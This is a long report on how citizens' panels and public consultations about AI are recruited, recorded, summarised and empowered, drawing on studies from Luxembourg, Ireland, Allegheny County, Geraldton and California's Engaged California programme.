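The choice of software also matters because outsiders who see an organiser set quotas, run a program and announce fifty names may suspect hand-picking. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose choosing with equal probability among all the panels that satisfy the quotas, which leaves the organiser no discretion once the quotas are fixed. They found this easy to explain to politicians as drawing fifty people from the pool, checking the quotas, and starting again if any quota isn't met. Repeating the draw this way could take far too long, so their program uses a faster method that gives the same odds. Organisers can also hold the final draw in public with a physical lottery. This protects well against a rigged draw but doesn't affect who enters the pool.

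### People the quotas miss

Suppose a ministry invites 10,000 people to a panel on AI, and 30% of the population distrusts the ministry. (All figures here are invented.) Of the 7,000 invited people who don't distrust it, 3% accept, which makes 210. Of the 3,000 who do, 1% accept, which makes 30. People who distrust the ministry are then 30 of the 240 who accepted, or 12.5%. A panel of 50 drawn from this pool would include about six of them, while a representative panel would include 15.

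Balancing the panel by age or region does not necessarily correct this. If distrust is equally common in every age group, age quotas leave the expected share of distrustful members at 12.5%. Suppose instead that 40% of the younger half of the population and 20% of the older half distrust the ministry. Giving each half 25 seats raises the expected share only to 12.9%. The organiser can truthfully announce that the panel matches the country by age, even though the share of distrustful people on it is less than half their share of the population.

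A real assembly came close to these invented figures. In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened 60 people to discuss climate policy. About 80% of the members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the public, so people who were not satisfied were about three-eighths as likely to have a seat as people who were. Low acceptance may not be the whole explanation, since the prime minister personally promoted the assembly and members may have warmed to him. In Austria, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues found that volunteers for an assembly on wealth inequality were more politically engaged than the general population and already more supportive of redistribution.

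The direct remedy is a quota for distrust. The ministry could ask volunteers how much they trust it and reserve fifteen seats for those who don't. Each distrustful volunteer would then have a one in two chance of a seat, and everyone else one in six. That is a large inequality, but it seems worth accepting when people may suspect that the panel's result is fixed. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* allows for balancing by attitude in some cases, though few organisers do it. The quota has weaknesses, because volunteers can lie on the form and a distrustful person who accepts a ministry's invitation may be less distrustful than one who threw it away.

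Organisers can also try to reduce refusals. For the German project Hallo Bundestag, they visited people who had not answered the invitation letter. This has reached people who do not vote or who feel powerless, according to Bürgerrat's *Participation strengthens trust in governments*. Changing the letter is cheaper. For *Representative Personalities?* (2024), Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues sent three versions to 14,999 Austrians. Compared with the usual version, which asked for ideas and solutions, one that stressed the value of different personal views raised acceptance by about 17%. It did not raise acceptance among people without the upper-secondary leaving certificate, whom organisers find hardest to recruit. Those who came felt more in control of their lives than the public did, whichever letter they had received.

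Distrust does not always keep people from taking part. In the University of Canberra's *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Australians who distrusted government preferred deliberation to other ways of making decisions. But stating that preference in a survey takes less commitment than giving up three weekends to deliberate for a ministry they distrust.

Random selection can also leave out small groups, even if everyone invited accepts. If 50 people are chosen at random, the chance that none of them belong to a group making up 5% of the population is about 8% (0.95^50), and the chance that at most one does is about 28%. If members of that group accept invitations at a third of the usual rate, the chance that none take part rises to about 42%.

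A quota can guarantee a small group two or three seats, but there are too many small groups for each to have a quota. If an assembly is permanent, small groups can take turns. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) gives the example of two groups that alternate in a panel's last seat. A one-off panel on AI cannot do this, so its organiser has to decide which small groups the subject affects most.

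### Do outsiders care who was in the room?

Most people never attend a mini-public, so their trust depends partly on what they hear about its members. In late 2022, an online experiment asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge an imaginary decision about a universal basic income of €200 a week. Some read that parliament had decided alone, and others that it had first consulted a mini-public. The mini-public was described either as closely mirroring the population or as having too many graduates or too many people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income, by 5 or 20 percentage points. In every version the decision went against what the respondent wanted, so respondents could not favour the process just because they liked the result.

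The representative mini-public raised ratings of fairness and willingness to accept the decision by about 60% of a standard deviation, a large effect for a short text. Having 5 percentage points too many people from the other side cut the gain roughly in half, and having 20 points too many eliminated it. Having too many graduates also reduced the gain.

This standard is hard to meet because, on a question that divides the country evenly, a randomly chosen group of 50 people will be off by more than 5 points about half the time. Organisers who want to avoid that need a quota for opinions on the issue as well as for age and sex. But the experiment probably overstates the danger, because respondents learned the exact size of the bias, which newspapers rarely report. It also covered only one policy, in a country where mini-publics are unusually well known.

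A second experiment used real figures from the Luxembourg assembly. In May and June 2022, while the assembly was still meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and randomly divided them into seven groups. Six groups each read one fact about the members, and the seventh read none. One group read that 43% of members found politics very interesting, against 24% of the public. Another read that 53% of both members and residents had only Luxembourgish nationality, which was the only perfect match among the six facts. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept recommendations from an assembly like this one.

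None of the six messages made a statistically significant difference overall, but some had effects within subgroups. Among people who had not supported such assemblies beforehand, the message about nationality raised average acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. Among earlier supporters, acceptance fell when they read that the assembly had too few people with little education, or too many supporters of the government or of climate action. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but they tested many subgroups, and some differences of this size would arise by chance.

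The two experiments may differ because people don't examine a panel's membership until the panel tells them something they dislike. The Irish respondents had just lost on a policy they cared about, while the Luxembourg assembly had not yet recommended anything. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but a convener should probably expect such scrutiny and have the figures ready before the recommendations come out.

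Outsiders also seem to trust a mini-public more when they see its members as people like themselves. *How minipublics can help democracy* (van Dijk, Pow and Marien) summarises a 2019 survey in Northern Ireland. The 1,018 respondents read about a real one-day event in Belfast, where 49 residents had discussed whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the participants' similarity to themselves at 6.1 on average, and politicians' at 2.5. For each extra point of similarity to the participants, respondents were roughly 0.6 points more willing to accept the event's result, after allowing for their own views on the union.

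This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, with people who like citizens' assemblies deciding that the members resemble them. But "people like me" did not mean "people who agree with me". Unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated the importance of including unionists at 7.9. Including politicians scored 4.3, though Northern Ireland had been without a devolved government for more than two years, which probably lowered that score.

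### Should organised groups have seats?

One reason to give seats to organised groups and the people most affected is that random selection can miss small groups. Illustrators whose work has trained an image model may be far fewer than 5% of the population, so a random panel on AI and copyright would usually have none. Their association also knows things that panel members would take weeks to learn, and it can keep asking about the recommendations after the panel has ended. The public might welcome including affected people and organised groups, since almost half of Australians in the University of Canberra's report wanted decisions to come from dialogue with citizens and affected groups.

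The main objection to giving professional advocates seats is their effect on the discussion. An advocate has rehearsed the arguments and usually can't concede a point without asking their employer, while the other members are there to learn and may change their minds. If illustrators get a seat, AI companies will ask for one too, and they can send better-paid people. Each seat for a spokesperson also leaves one fewer for someone chosen by lot, which weakens the claim that the members are ordinary people.

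For most panels, it is better to give organisations a role without a vote. They can comment on the briefing, give evidence, answer questions and sit on the oversight group. Affected individuals, unlike their spokespeople, can be full members. The organiser could send extra invitations to illustrators, say, and reserve three seats for them, filled by lot. Organisations need seats if the panel's task is to negotiate an agreement that they must then carry out. But that is a negotiation between interests, and the organiser shouldn't present it as the voice of the public. Even a well-balanced panel doesn't settle whether a few people may decide for everyone else.

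### What to publish about recruitment

Before the draw, the organiser should publish the quotas with a reason for each, the invitation letter, the name of whoever sent it, the payment offered and the software. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a guide for practitioners, recommends putting the rules of the whole procedure into one document. Afterwards, people need to see how the group changed at each stage. For the ministry's imaginary panel, the essential table would be short:

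| Stage | People | Share who distrust the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,000 | 30% (estimated from a public survey) |
| Accepted | 240 | 12.5% |
| Given a seat | 50 | 30% |
| Present on the last day | 44 | 23% |

A press release would normally mention only the third row. The second row shows how much the quota had to correct, and the last shows that some of that correction was later lost, because five of the six people who left were among the fifteen who distrusted the ministry. The organiser should add similar columns for age, education and views on the issue, but leave out any figure that would identify a member.

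People who ignore a letter don't explain why, so their reasons need to be researched. The organiser could telephone a few hundred of them and ask whether they were busy, uninterested, nervous about speaking or convinced that the result was already fixed. If many give the last answer, the ministry will know before the panel meets that distrust is keeping people away.

Dropouts are common enough to plan for. At Belgium's G1000, a large citizens' forum, about 70% of the people selected turned up, and at the Dutch Civic Forum 52% did. Luxembourg appointed 40 substitutes for the 60 members of its citizens' assembly. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of substitutes as a separate selection problem. The organiser should draw substitutes by published rules before the first session. The organiser should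 also report when each one joined and which sessions they had missed, because a substitute who arrives on the last weekend restores the group's balance without having heard the evidence.

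## Recording, summarising and publishing what people said

The officials who act on public advice usually weren't there when people gave it. They read a report, and busy ones read only the summary. A ministry can therefore work hard to include people who distrust it and still leave their views out of what the minister reads.

### From a remark to a recommendation

Suppose a hospital consults patients about an AI model that would decide how urgently each person in the emergency department needs a doctor. One woman says, "I don't want a computer deciding who gets seen first. My mother couldn't explain her pain to a nurse, never mind a machine, and nobody asked us before you bought it."

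| Stage | What someone writes | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Note | "Worried about AI, mother had trouble describing pain" | The refusal, and the complaint that nobody asked |
| Category | "Accuracy and communication" | The mother |
| Summary | "Some participants were concerned about patients who have difficulty communicating" | How many said so, and how strongly |
| Recommendation | "Test the model with patients who have difficulty communicating" | Any sign that the speaker wanted no model at all |

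She asked the hospital not to use the model, but the report presents her as someone with an idea for improving it. The note-taker left out her request, so nobody working from the notes could restore it. Each step is defensible, since nobody can write down everything and a report has to group comments. The recommendation is also sensible, and she might support it.

The note-taker could have caught this by reading the note back to her. The organiser should also number each comment, keep its original wording and include a category for "don't do this".

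### Twenty comments, two headlines

Categories can change a result even when every note is accurate. Imagine that a state asks whether companies should be allowed to release more powerful AI models and receives 20 comments:

| Position | Comments |
|---|---|
| Release them under the present rules | 4 |
| Release them only after an independent body has tested them | 7 |
| Release them only once developers must pay for any harm | 3 |
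| Don't release them | 5 |
| Something else (a data centre's water use) | 1 |

One analyst counts everyone who could accept a release under some conditions, finds 14 of the 20, and writes the headline "70% support release of advanced AI". Another counts everyone who rejects a release under the present rules, finds 15, and writes "75% oppose release of advanced AI under current rules". Both counts are correct, and both include the ten people who attached a condition, so a company could quote the first headline and a campaign group the second. Publishing the table would let readers see the overlap.

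Analysts may also disagree about individual comments. "I suppose it's fine if someone checks it" could express conditional support or indifference. To test agreement, two people usually label the comments separately and calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. If they agree on 16 of 20 comments and would be expected to agree on 10 by chance, a common measure called Cohen's kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The organiser should publish the disputed comments along with the score.

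### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that the ordinary record-keeping of public agencies leaves out the most serious objections. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records things it can count and file, such as meetings, attendance and comments by topic. It usually sets these categories before anyone speaks, and a demand to scrap the whole system doesn't fit any of them. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, drawing on James Scott's account of how states simplify society to administer it. They think sincere officials fall into it as easily as cynical ones.

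Researchers studied 22 documents about three American technologies, including contracts, evaluations and ordinances. In each, they looked at who speaks, which words describe the public's contribution, how the text justifies decisions and where the public appears. They also looked for points that community groups had made elsewhere but the document left out.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores families for risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. A county information sheet calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project, but the passage doesn't report what anyone said at them. An evaluation lists the stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows that the families whose data the tool uses took part. The evaluation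 records a question about whether the tool would collect new data, and the presenters' reply that it used only data the county already had. Affected families had raised a deeper objection with other researchers, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection.

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. In September 2020, despite sustained opposition from civil rights groups, the council voted to extend it. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Explaining his vote, Councilmember James Tate said that crime victims "want any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge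 of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another. An ordinance in 2021 required a hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for "exigent circumstances" and let the police define them.

An ordinance in Oakland, California, forbids the city to acquire surveillance technology without the council's approval. Before approving it, the council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Pandey and Saxena identify four reasons why Oakland partly escaped the trap: the power to refuse was in law before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and the police had to report on it every year. Oakland's council could not lawfully act until it had considered the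 commission's advice, whereas Allegheny County could consult people and then report that it had.

The escape was only partial because the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission requested.

The evidence is strongest for Allegheny, where readers can compare the county's claim of engagement with its own list of who was engaged. It is weaker for Detroit, because the source for the 2020 hearing is a report by WDET, a local radio station. A journalist chose the quotations, so they can't show what the city itself wrote down. The council may also have understood Petty and still voted the other way, which would not be a fault in the record.

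Pandey and Saxena chose the cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so the study can't show how common it is. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion. They didn't publish an agreement score, although deciding what a document has left out takes a lot of judgment. The Bay Area planning agencies don't fit the theory well, because they reported the charge of bias to their own boards, which shows that officials can record fundamental dissent when they choose to. Recording it didn't give the Bay Area's dissenters any power, which supports Pandey and Saxena's view that the legal arrangements matter more than better notes.

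### The Participation Ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a much more detailed record for AI projects, called the Participation Ledger. This database links what people contribute to later changes in an AI system and to tests of whether those changes worked.

Mushkani gives the example of a workshop where participants use an AI image generator to redesign a waterfront and notice that it leaves out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would record the following:

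1. A **contribution**: the participants' prompt and their reason for objecting, with the terms on which they agreed to its use and any payment.
2. A **change**: the developers' new instructions to the generator, linked to that contribution.
3. A **test**: a fixed set of prompts, with the participants' own criteria for scoring the images.
4. An **evaluation run**: the result of the test on a particular version of the model.

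If the next version fails the test, a steward acting for the participants can issue a "voucher" that pauses the feature until the developers fix it. The voucher works only if the organisation using the generator has agreed to obey it. The people who contributed the test receive "credits", which a contract could convert into money.

Participants (or their stewards), developers, evaluators and the organisation using the system all help create the record. Auditors can read the relevant parts if the organisation gives them access. Names, payment details and interview extracts can stay in a separate, restricted store.

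Each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, to expose tampering. It can also include the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites an old comment, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who controls the whole database could recalculate every hash, so Mushkani suggests periodically storing a hash with an outside service.

The ledger can show that nobody has altered an entry since the outside service received the hash, but not that every comment was entered or that a comment caused the change linked to it. Developers who had already planned a change could link it to a convenient comment. Mushkani treats such selective linking as a primary risk, and suggests letting stewards co-sign changes or block a release that lacks the required links.

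Mushkani has checked that the format can hold sample records, but has not reported a trial in a working public service. There is stronger evidence that better records are needed. Mushkani examined the documents of four urban AI projects, including some of his own. Only one project specified what participants were paid, and none fully documented the terms of consent or the links between contributions and changes.

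Pandey and Saxena would probably object that the ledger is only a better way to file comments. The ledger defines participation as influence that someone can link to a change, and the hospital patient who wanted no model could not link her comment to one. But the database would still hold her comment, and an auditor could ask for a list of all comments not linked to a change. A small consultation could get much of this benefit from a spreadsheet listing each comment's number, wording, category and place in the report.

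### AI summaries and AI moderators

A large consultation can produce more text than its staff have time to read. California's environmental agency has a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Without an AI summary, even an imperfect one, those comments may go unread.

*How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, from the state's Office of Data and Innovation, is an unusually frank account of one attempt to summarise comments with a language model. Over ten weeks, 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments on how to make government more efficient. The office planned to have the model extract the proposed solutions and then count which were most popular. The comments were too long and complicated for that, so the office sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes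 instead of ranking the solutions. Researchers labelled a random sample by hand and drew up categories, the model labelled the rest, and staff checked its work.

Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes gave a comment all 65 when it couldn't place it. That error is easy to spot, but staff might have missed a more plausible one, such as a refusal filed under "suggestions for improvement", unless they happened to check that comment. The office kept its prompts and recorded the model versions so that it could reuse and audit them.

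The opinion-grouping tool Polis avoids some of this by having people vote on one another's statements. They can agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. To find statements that every group supports, one of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 20% of another scores 0.18, while one accepted by 65% and 60% scores 0.39. A big group therefore can't simply outvote a small one. In a 2015 consultation on Uber, people on opposite sides agreed on measures such as registering private cars that carry passengers.

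This works well for finding compromises but poorly for reporting disagreement. If 90% of one group wanted to ban a kind of AI model and 20% of the other did, the ban would rank near the bottom of the list. Someone who read only the consensus statements would not learn that one group overwhelmingly wanted it.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, writes a compromise statement for a small group. Each member submits an opinion. A language model drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them and combines the predictions to select one. Members criticise that statement and the model revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, finding them clearer and less biased, and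 members' views often moved closer together. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and Google DeepMind was testing its own system. A statement everyone can accept may also omit the point one member cared about most, so organisers should publish the original opinions with it.

AI can also moderate discussions. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a report on a discussion among more than 700 Californians, describes a Stanford platform that keeps the conversation civil, encourages everyone to speak and to consider arguments on both sides, and helps each group prepare questions for a plenary session. A convener can run many small groups this way without hiring a facilitator for each.

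Some people will stay away from a meeting if AI helps run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, gave 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of deliberation in which either AI or humans carried out tasks such as moderation. People were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse, especially if they thought AI was risky. They were reacting to a description, and might have felt differently after trying it. But in a consultation about AI, using AI this way may put off the people whose worries the convener needs to hear. Offering a human-run group as well would reduce this problem.

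If the organiser publishes the comments, participants can look up their own comment and see which labels it received. They can also search for words like "ban" and "stop" and check whether the summary mentions the comments that contain them. They can ask how many of the model's labels a person checked, and how many of the checked labels were wrong.

### Comments that no member of the public wrote

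Language models can write submissions as easily as they summarise them. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, reports that Southern California's main air pollution authority received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments and then dropped a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. Weinberg first writes that the comments "appear to have contributed" to the decision, but later treats them as its cause. Showing that they caused it would require evidence from the people who voted, who may have had other reasons to reject a plan affecting millions of homes.

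California's Senate Bill 1159 would specify that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. As Weinberg acknowledges, agencies would still have to work out which comments came from people. Software that detects machine-written prose would flag legitimate comments, since someone writing in a second language may reasonably use AI to express their own opinion. Agencies need to know whether a real person knowingly sent the comment.

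An agency could estimate how many submissions are false by asking a random sample of the supposed senders whether they wrote them. If it contacted 200 and 120 said no, about 60% of the submissions would be false, give or take 7 percentage points. In practice many people wouldn't answer, and the agency would have to report them separately, because a missing reply could mean that the name was false or that the person was busy.

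It also helps to judge comments by their reasons instead of counting them like votes, because repeating an argument twenty thousand times adds no new reasons. If an agency ranks themes by how often they appear, anyone with a language model can easily move a theme to the top by generating many comments.

### Engaged California's exercise on AI

California brought many of these methods together in 2026. Engaged California, a programme run by the Office of Data and Innovation, had previously consulted state employees and survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires. On 7 May it opened its first statewide exercise, on how AI affects work. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the questionnaire closed on 2 July. The questions covered how AI had affected people's jobs, what they expected it to do to the economy and what the government should do.

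Small online discussions followed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) had promised that participants would be "reflective of the California workforce". But the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* says the state would choose them by lottery from questionnaire respondents who expressed interest. In all, more than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*.

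The invitation, Engaged California (2026), introduced the subject with five worries: whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap, whether people could trust its work, and what it meant for ethics and privacy. It mentioned no possible benefits alongside them. The invitation therefore leaned against AI, unlike the European panel on virtual worlds, whose question leaned towards the technology. A survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found anxiety and uncertainty about AI, so the worries were probably real, but the invitation may have amplified them.

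The plan for processing the comments was better. Staff would use a language model to query and sort the comments, and a dashboard would show which regions and industries were missing. Officials told Government Technology that the raw data was available for independent analysis and that opening up the data, code and methods was a "key principle".

The governor announced the final report on 13 October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most supported themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. None of the three is specifically about jobs, although the exercise was about work. Participants may have used the open questions to raise what mattered more to them, which would be to the programme's credit. The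 choice of categories could also explain the result, for instance if it split comments about jobs across several themes. Anyone with the raw comments could check this by counting how many mention jobs.

It would also help to know how the office measured "strongest support", since it had found that the state employees' comments couldn't justify a ranking. Votes in the live discussions would be a better measure than how often a theme came up in the questionnaire, because people may mention the same theme without agreeing about it.

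The timing also invites suspicion. Engaged California says it shapes policy "before decisions are made", but the governor signed new worker protections on 30 September (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), thirteen days before the public report came out. Officials may have read the comments earlier, but outsiders had no report to compare with the new laws when they were signed.

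There was little sign of organised opposition, at least in the legislature. A bill to make the programme permanent passed two Assembly committees by 15 votes to none, and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *AB 2103* (2026), lists no arguments against it. One of the two supporters it quotes, Project Liberty, works on deliberation platforms. Weinberg, who has praised the programme, belongs to Carnegie California, one of the programme's partners. The programme still needs an assessment from someone who had no part in it.

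The bill would bar outside funders from choosing topics and require yearly reports on who took part, the data sources and what happened to earlier recommendations. According to democracy.community's *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*, which supports the bill and this flexibility, it doesn't specify exactly what counts as a deliberation, so that the state can keep improving the process. But a less committed administration could use the same freedom to call an online questionnaire a deliberation.

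### Does openness raise trust?

Organisers often assume that people will trust a process more once they know how it works. Már and Gastil tested this in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (2021) by studying the Citizens' Initiative Review during the 2018 American elections. In these reviews, a small panel of residents examines a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement for voters.

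In California, 554 people read a panel's statement on rent control. The researchers randomly varied whether the description of the panel mentioned that its members were randomly selected, that it met for four days using a well-tested procedure, that it had access to independent experts, and that it heard from advocates on both sides. Mentioning the advocates lowered trust in mini-publics by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three details had no detectable effect.

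That drop is small and may be a fluke. Even if none of the four details mattered, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95^4). The drop was larger among Republicans, but the difference between the parties was not significant. The failure of the other three details is more informative, although each was only a phrase in a short description and a fuller account might have had more effect.

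People didn't need to trust mini-publics to learn from one. In Portland, Oregon, 54% of those who saw only the official voter pamphlet supported a housing measure, compared with 36% of those who also saw a mini-public's statement. Each group had about 70 people, and the effect of the statement varied between states. But Már and Gastil found no significant evidence in any of the three states that the effect depended on how much readers trusted mini-publics.

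The experiment tested transparency meant to persuade. A respondent who reads that a panel was "randomly selected" has to take the organiser's word for it. Transparency that allows checking requires different material:

| What the organiser says | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| "We heard from people across the state" | Numbers by region, and how people were invited |
| "Most participants supported release" | Every comment with its label, and the rule for counting conditional support |
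| "Staff reviewed the AI's work" | The prompts, the model version, and how many labels staff checked and corrected |
| "We removed fake submissions" | The test used, and the number removed |

Hardly anyone will open these files, so publishing them may not raise average trust. They are useful if one critic opens them and finds, say, that the software counted some votes twice, as it did in the AmericaSpeaks budget discussion. Checking may also lower trust, and it should if the process was bad. For the same reason, an organiser who stopped mentioning the advocates after reading Már and Gastil's results would be hiding something that critics need to know.

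Privacy limits what organisers can publish. A nurse who criticises the AI model used at a small town's only hospital is easy to identify even if the comment is published without a name. Organisers can withhold such comments from the public file, state how many they have withheld and let an independent auditor read them.

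## Deciding how much power participants hold

A convener can publish every comment it receives and still ignore them all. Participants' influence over the result depends on the powers they get at the start. They can have at least seven separate powers, although people often discuss the question as a choice between advice and control. Most of these powers are useful even if officials keep the final decision.

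| Power | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the question | A remit that rules out the answer participants want | Time, and perhaps a proposal the convener has no authority to carry out |
| Call witnesses | One-sided evidence | Fees and delay, and the risk of choosing someone persuasive and wrong |
| Replace a facilitator | Steering during the discussion | Lost days while a new one learns the subject |
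| Write the text | Officials softening a demand | Slower drafting, and wording that lawyers may have to repair |
| Record dissent | A false consensus | A divided report, which officials can cite as a reason to do nothing |
| Send a proposal to a vote | Officials shelving it | A campaign, and voters who may know little about the proposal |
| Check what follows | Officials quietly dropping a promise | Years of members' time, plus staff and access to documents |

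A convener could make a panel's decision binding and still withhold all seven of these powers. If officials wrote the question, picked the speakers and drafted the options, that panel would have less control over the result than an advisory panel that did these things itself.

Members can also misuse these powers. A faction might try to remove a facilitator for letting its opponents speak, so replacing one should require a large majority and the agreement of someone outside the group.

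### Two budget panels in Western Australia

In 2013 and 2014 the city of Greater Geraldton, with about 40,000 people, gave several of these powers to two panels of randomly selected residents. The first panel, of 28 people, ranked 130 infrastructure projects for a ten-year programme worth more than A$70 million (Weymouth and Hartz-Karp, 2019, *Participation in planning and governance*). The second, of 35, reviewed the city's operating budget for the next year, which was about the same size.

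The first panel needed a way to compare projects as different as a runway extension and a youth centre. Members drew up criteria based on what they valued about living in the area. The city's chief executive preferred management's standard criteria, but the panel kept its own. Managers then scored every project using the standard criteria, and their list was fairly similar to the panel's. The panel proposed giving both systems equal weight, and the elected council accepted.

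Members could cross-examine expert witnesses. After each session they met a review committee of outsiders, including a lawyer, with no organiser in the room. A property manager on the second panel was supposed to present its recommendation on property management to a public meeting, but he argued for the opposite, which suited developers. Other members complained, and the committee investigated and gave him an official warning.

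The first panel met for four and a half Saturdays and the second for eight. Several members said they only learned how to do the work around the fourth week. A panel that meets for a single weekend could formally have all seven powers but hardly use them.

### Where people place participation on the ladder

Keiron Bailey and Ted Grossardt, two American researchers, have used Arnstein's ladder as a measuring tool since 1999. At public meetings and professional events, they show the audience the ladder and ask which rung describes public involvement now and which would be ideal. People answer anonymously on keypads and see the group's results at once. Bailey and Grossardt call the difference between the two answers the Arnstein gap.

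By 2007, Bailey and Grossardt had more than 500 responses from members of the public in four American states and 113 from professionals. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, the public rated current practice at 3.5 on average, between informing and consultation, and professionals rated it at 4.5. Both groups placed the ideal just above 6, which is partnership. *Culture, Justice and the Arnstein Gap* (Bailey and Grossardt, 2007) calls the professionals' higher rating of their own work the "Professionals' Conceit".

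Bailey and Grossardt (2025), in *The Arnstein Gap*, report more than 8,000 responses from 24 countries since 2005, with over 96% choosing the sixth rung as the ideal. In most forums, the average rating of current practice was between 2.8 and 3.4. It was 2.2 in two forums of about fifty people each, in Bucharest and Bogotá, although Colombia's constitution gives citizens unusually strong rights to participate. The smallest gap between ideal and current practice, just over two rungs, was in Vienna in 2007.

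People rarely reach 96% agreement when they have eight options, so the figure needs explaining. The audiences had come to a planning meeting or a professional event. The rungs also have loaded names, and "partnership" sounds much nicer than "manipulation" or "placation". One participant in New Zealand wrote that the result matched the lecture's prediction. If the audience heard that prediction before voting, it may have influenced the vote.

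Other researchers have found a weaker version of the same pattern. Weymouth and Hartz-Karp sent the ladder questions, with a short explanation of each rung, to 2,000 randomly selected residents of Greater Geraldton. Those who replied also put current practice between informing and consultation, but their average ideal was 5.7, compared with 6.1 in the American data. In Kansas City, 74 of 87 respondents (85%) to a survey about a streetcar project chose partnership.

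The researcher in Kansas City, a graduate student named Wood, had planned to ask the questions at the city's meetings. Officials wanted him to reword the ladder so that nobody would think their government could be "less than democratic". Wood took this as a request to remove the lower half of the ladder, refused, and had to find another way to run the survey.

The gap shows that people want more influence than they think they have. It doesn't measure their actual influence, because someone who has never followed a decision to its end can only guess at it. Almost nobody chose citizen control, so the gap doesn't show a wish to take over. Even so, Bailey and Grossardt write that fear of citizen control has sometimes made experts less willing to listen.

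### Why a convener should not promise trust or consensus

Some planners think it is a mistake even to aim for agreement when a dispute is bitter. In the American Planning Association's *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Bailey describes 90-minute meetings with hundreds of participants, where rival factions have already clashed in the car park. Bailey argues that a project with trust or consensus as its goal is "doomed" in such conditions, because asking for trust invites ridicule and pursuing consensus leaves people out. Bailey and Grossardt add that planners are not residents' friends and should not presume intimacy with people whose taxes pay for the project.

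Organizers can aim for a process that satisfies even people who dislike every option. *It's A Kind of Magic!* (Bailey, 2026) describes a meeting at which 59 people rated twelve possible futures for a large nuclear plant. The average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 5.4 out of 9, but the process was rated 7.8.

The advice about promises is sound, because a convener can promise to publish every objection but can't promise that people will trust the convener. But satisfaction is a poor replacement goal, because people can be very pleased with a process that is manipulating them, as Arnstein's neighbourhood council was. The high scores are also ratings of a method that Bailey and Grossardt designed. Asking participants whether they got a witness they requested, or whether anyone changed their text without permission, would reveal more.

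A large gap is also a reason to be careful with small groups. Bailey argues in *Mobilizing the Arnstein Gap for better planning* that intensive work with a few people is wasted while most of the public doubts the project or its sponsor. Fewer than ten people came to one meeting about the nuclear plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and all of them put public involvement on the bottom rung. The organisers then used a game show to explain the basic facts, and attendance grew at later meetings. Bailey also warns that officials who let an advisory board stand in for the public may face a crisis when everyone else finds out and turns up.

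### Lafont's objection to binding decisions

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that everyone else would have a legitimate complaint. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, argues that letting mini-publics make binding decisions would make a political system less democratic, even if the decisions were better. The argument assumes that people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they must obey as their own. It then runs roughly as follows:

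1. People outside a mini-public did not choose its members.
2. They cannot hold the members to account, for instance by voting them out.
3. They therefore need another reason to accept the decision. Either the members judge better than the public does, or the members are like them.
4. The first reason proves too much. A panel of experts might judge better still, and if uninformed opinion deserves no hearing, it is hard to say why the public should vote in elections.
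5. The second reason fails on contested questions. A panel that mirrors a divided country is itself divided, so its majority can't share everyone's values.
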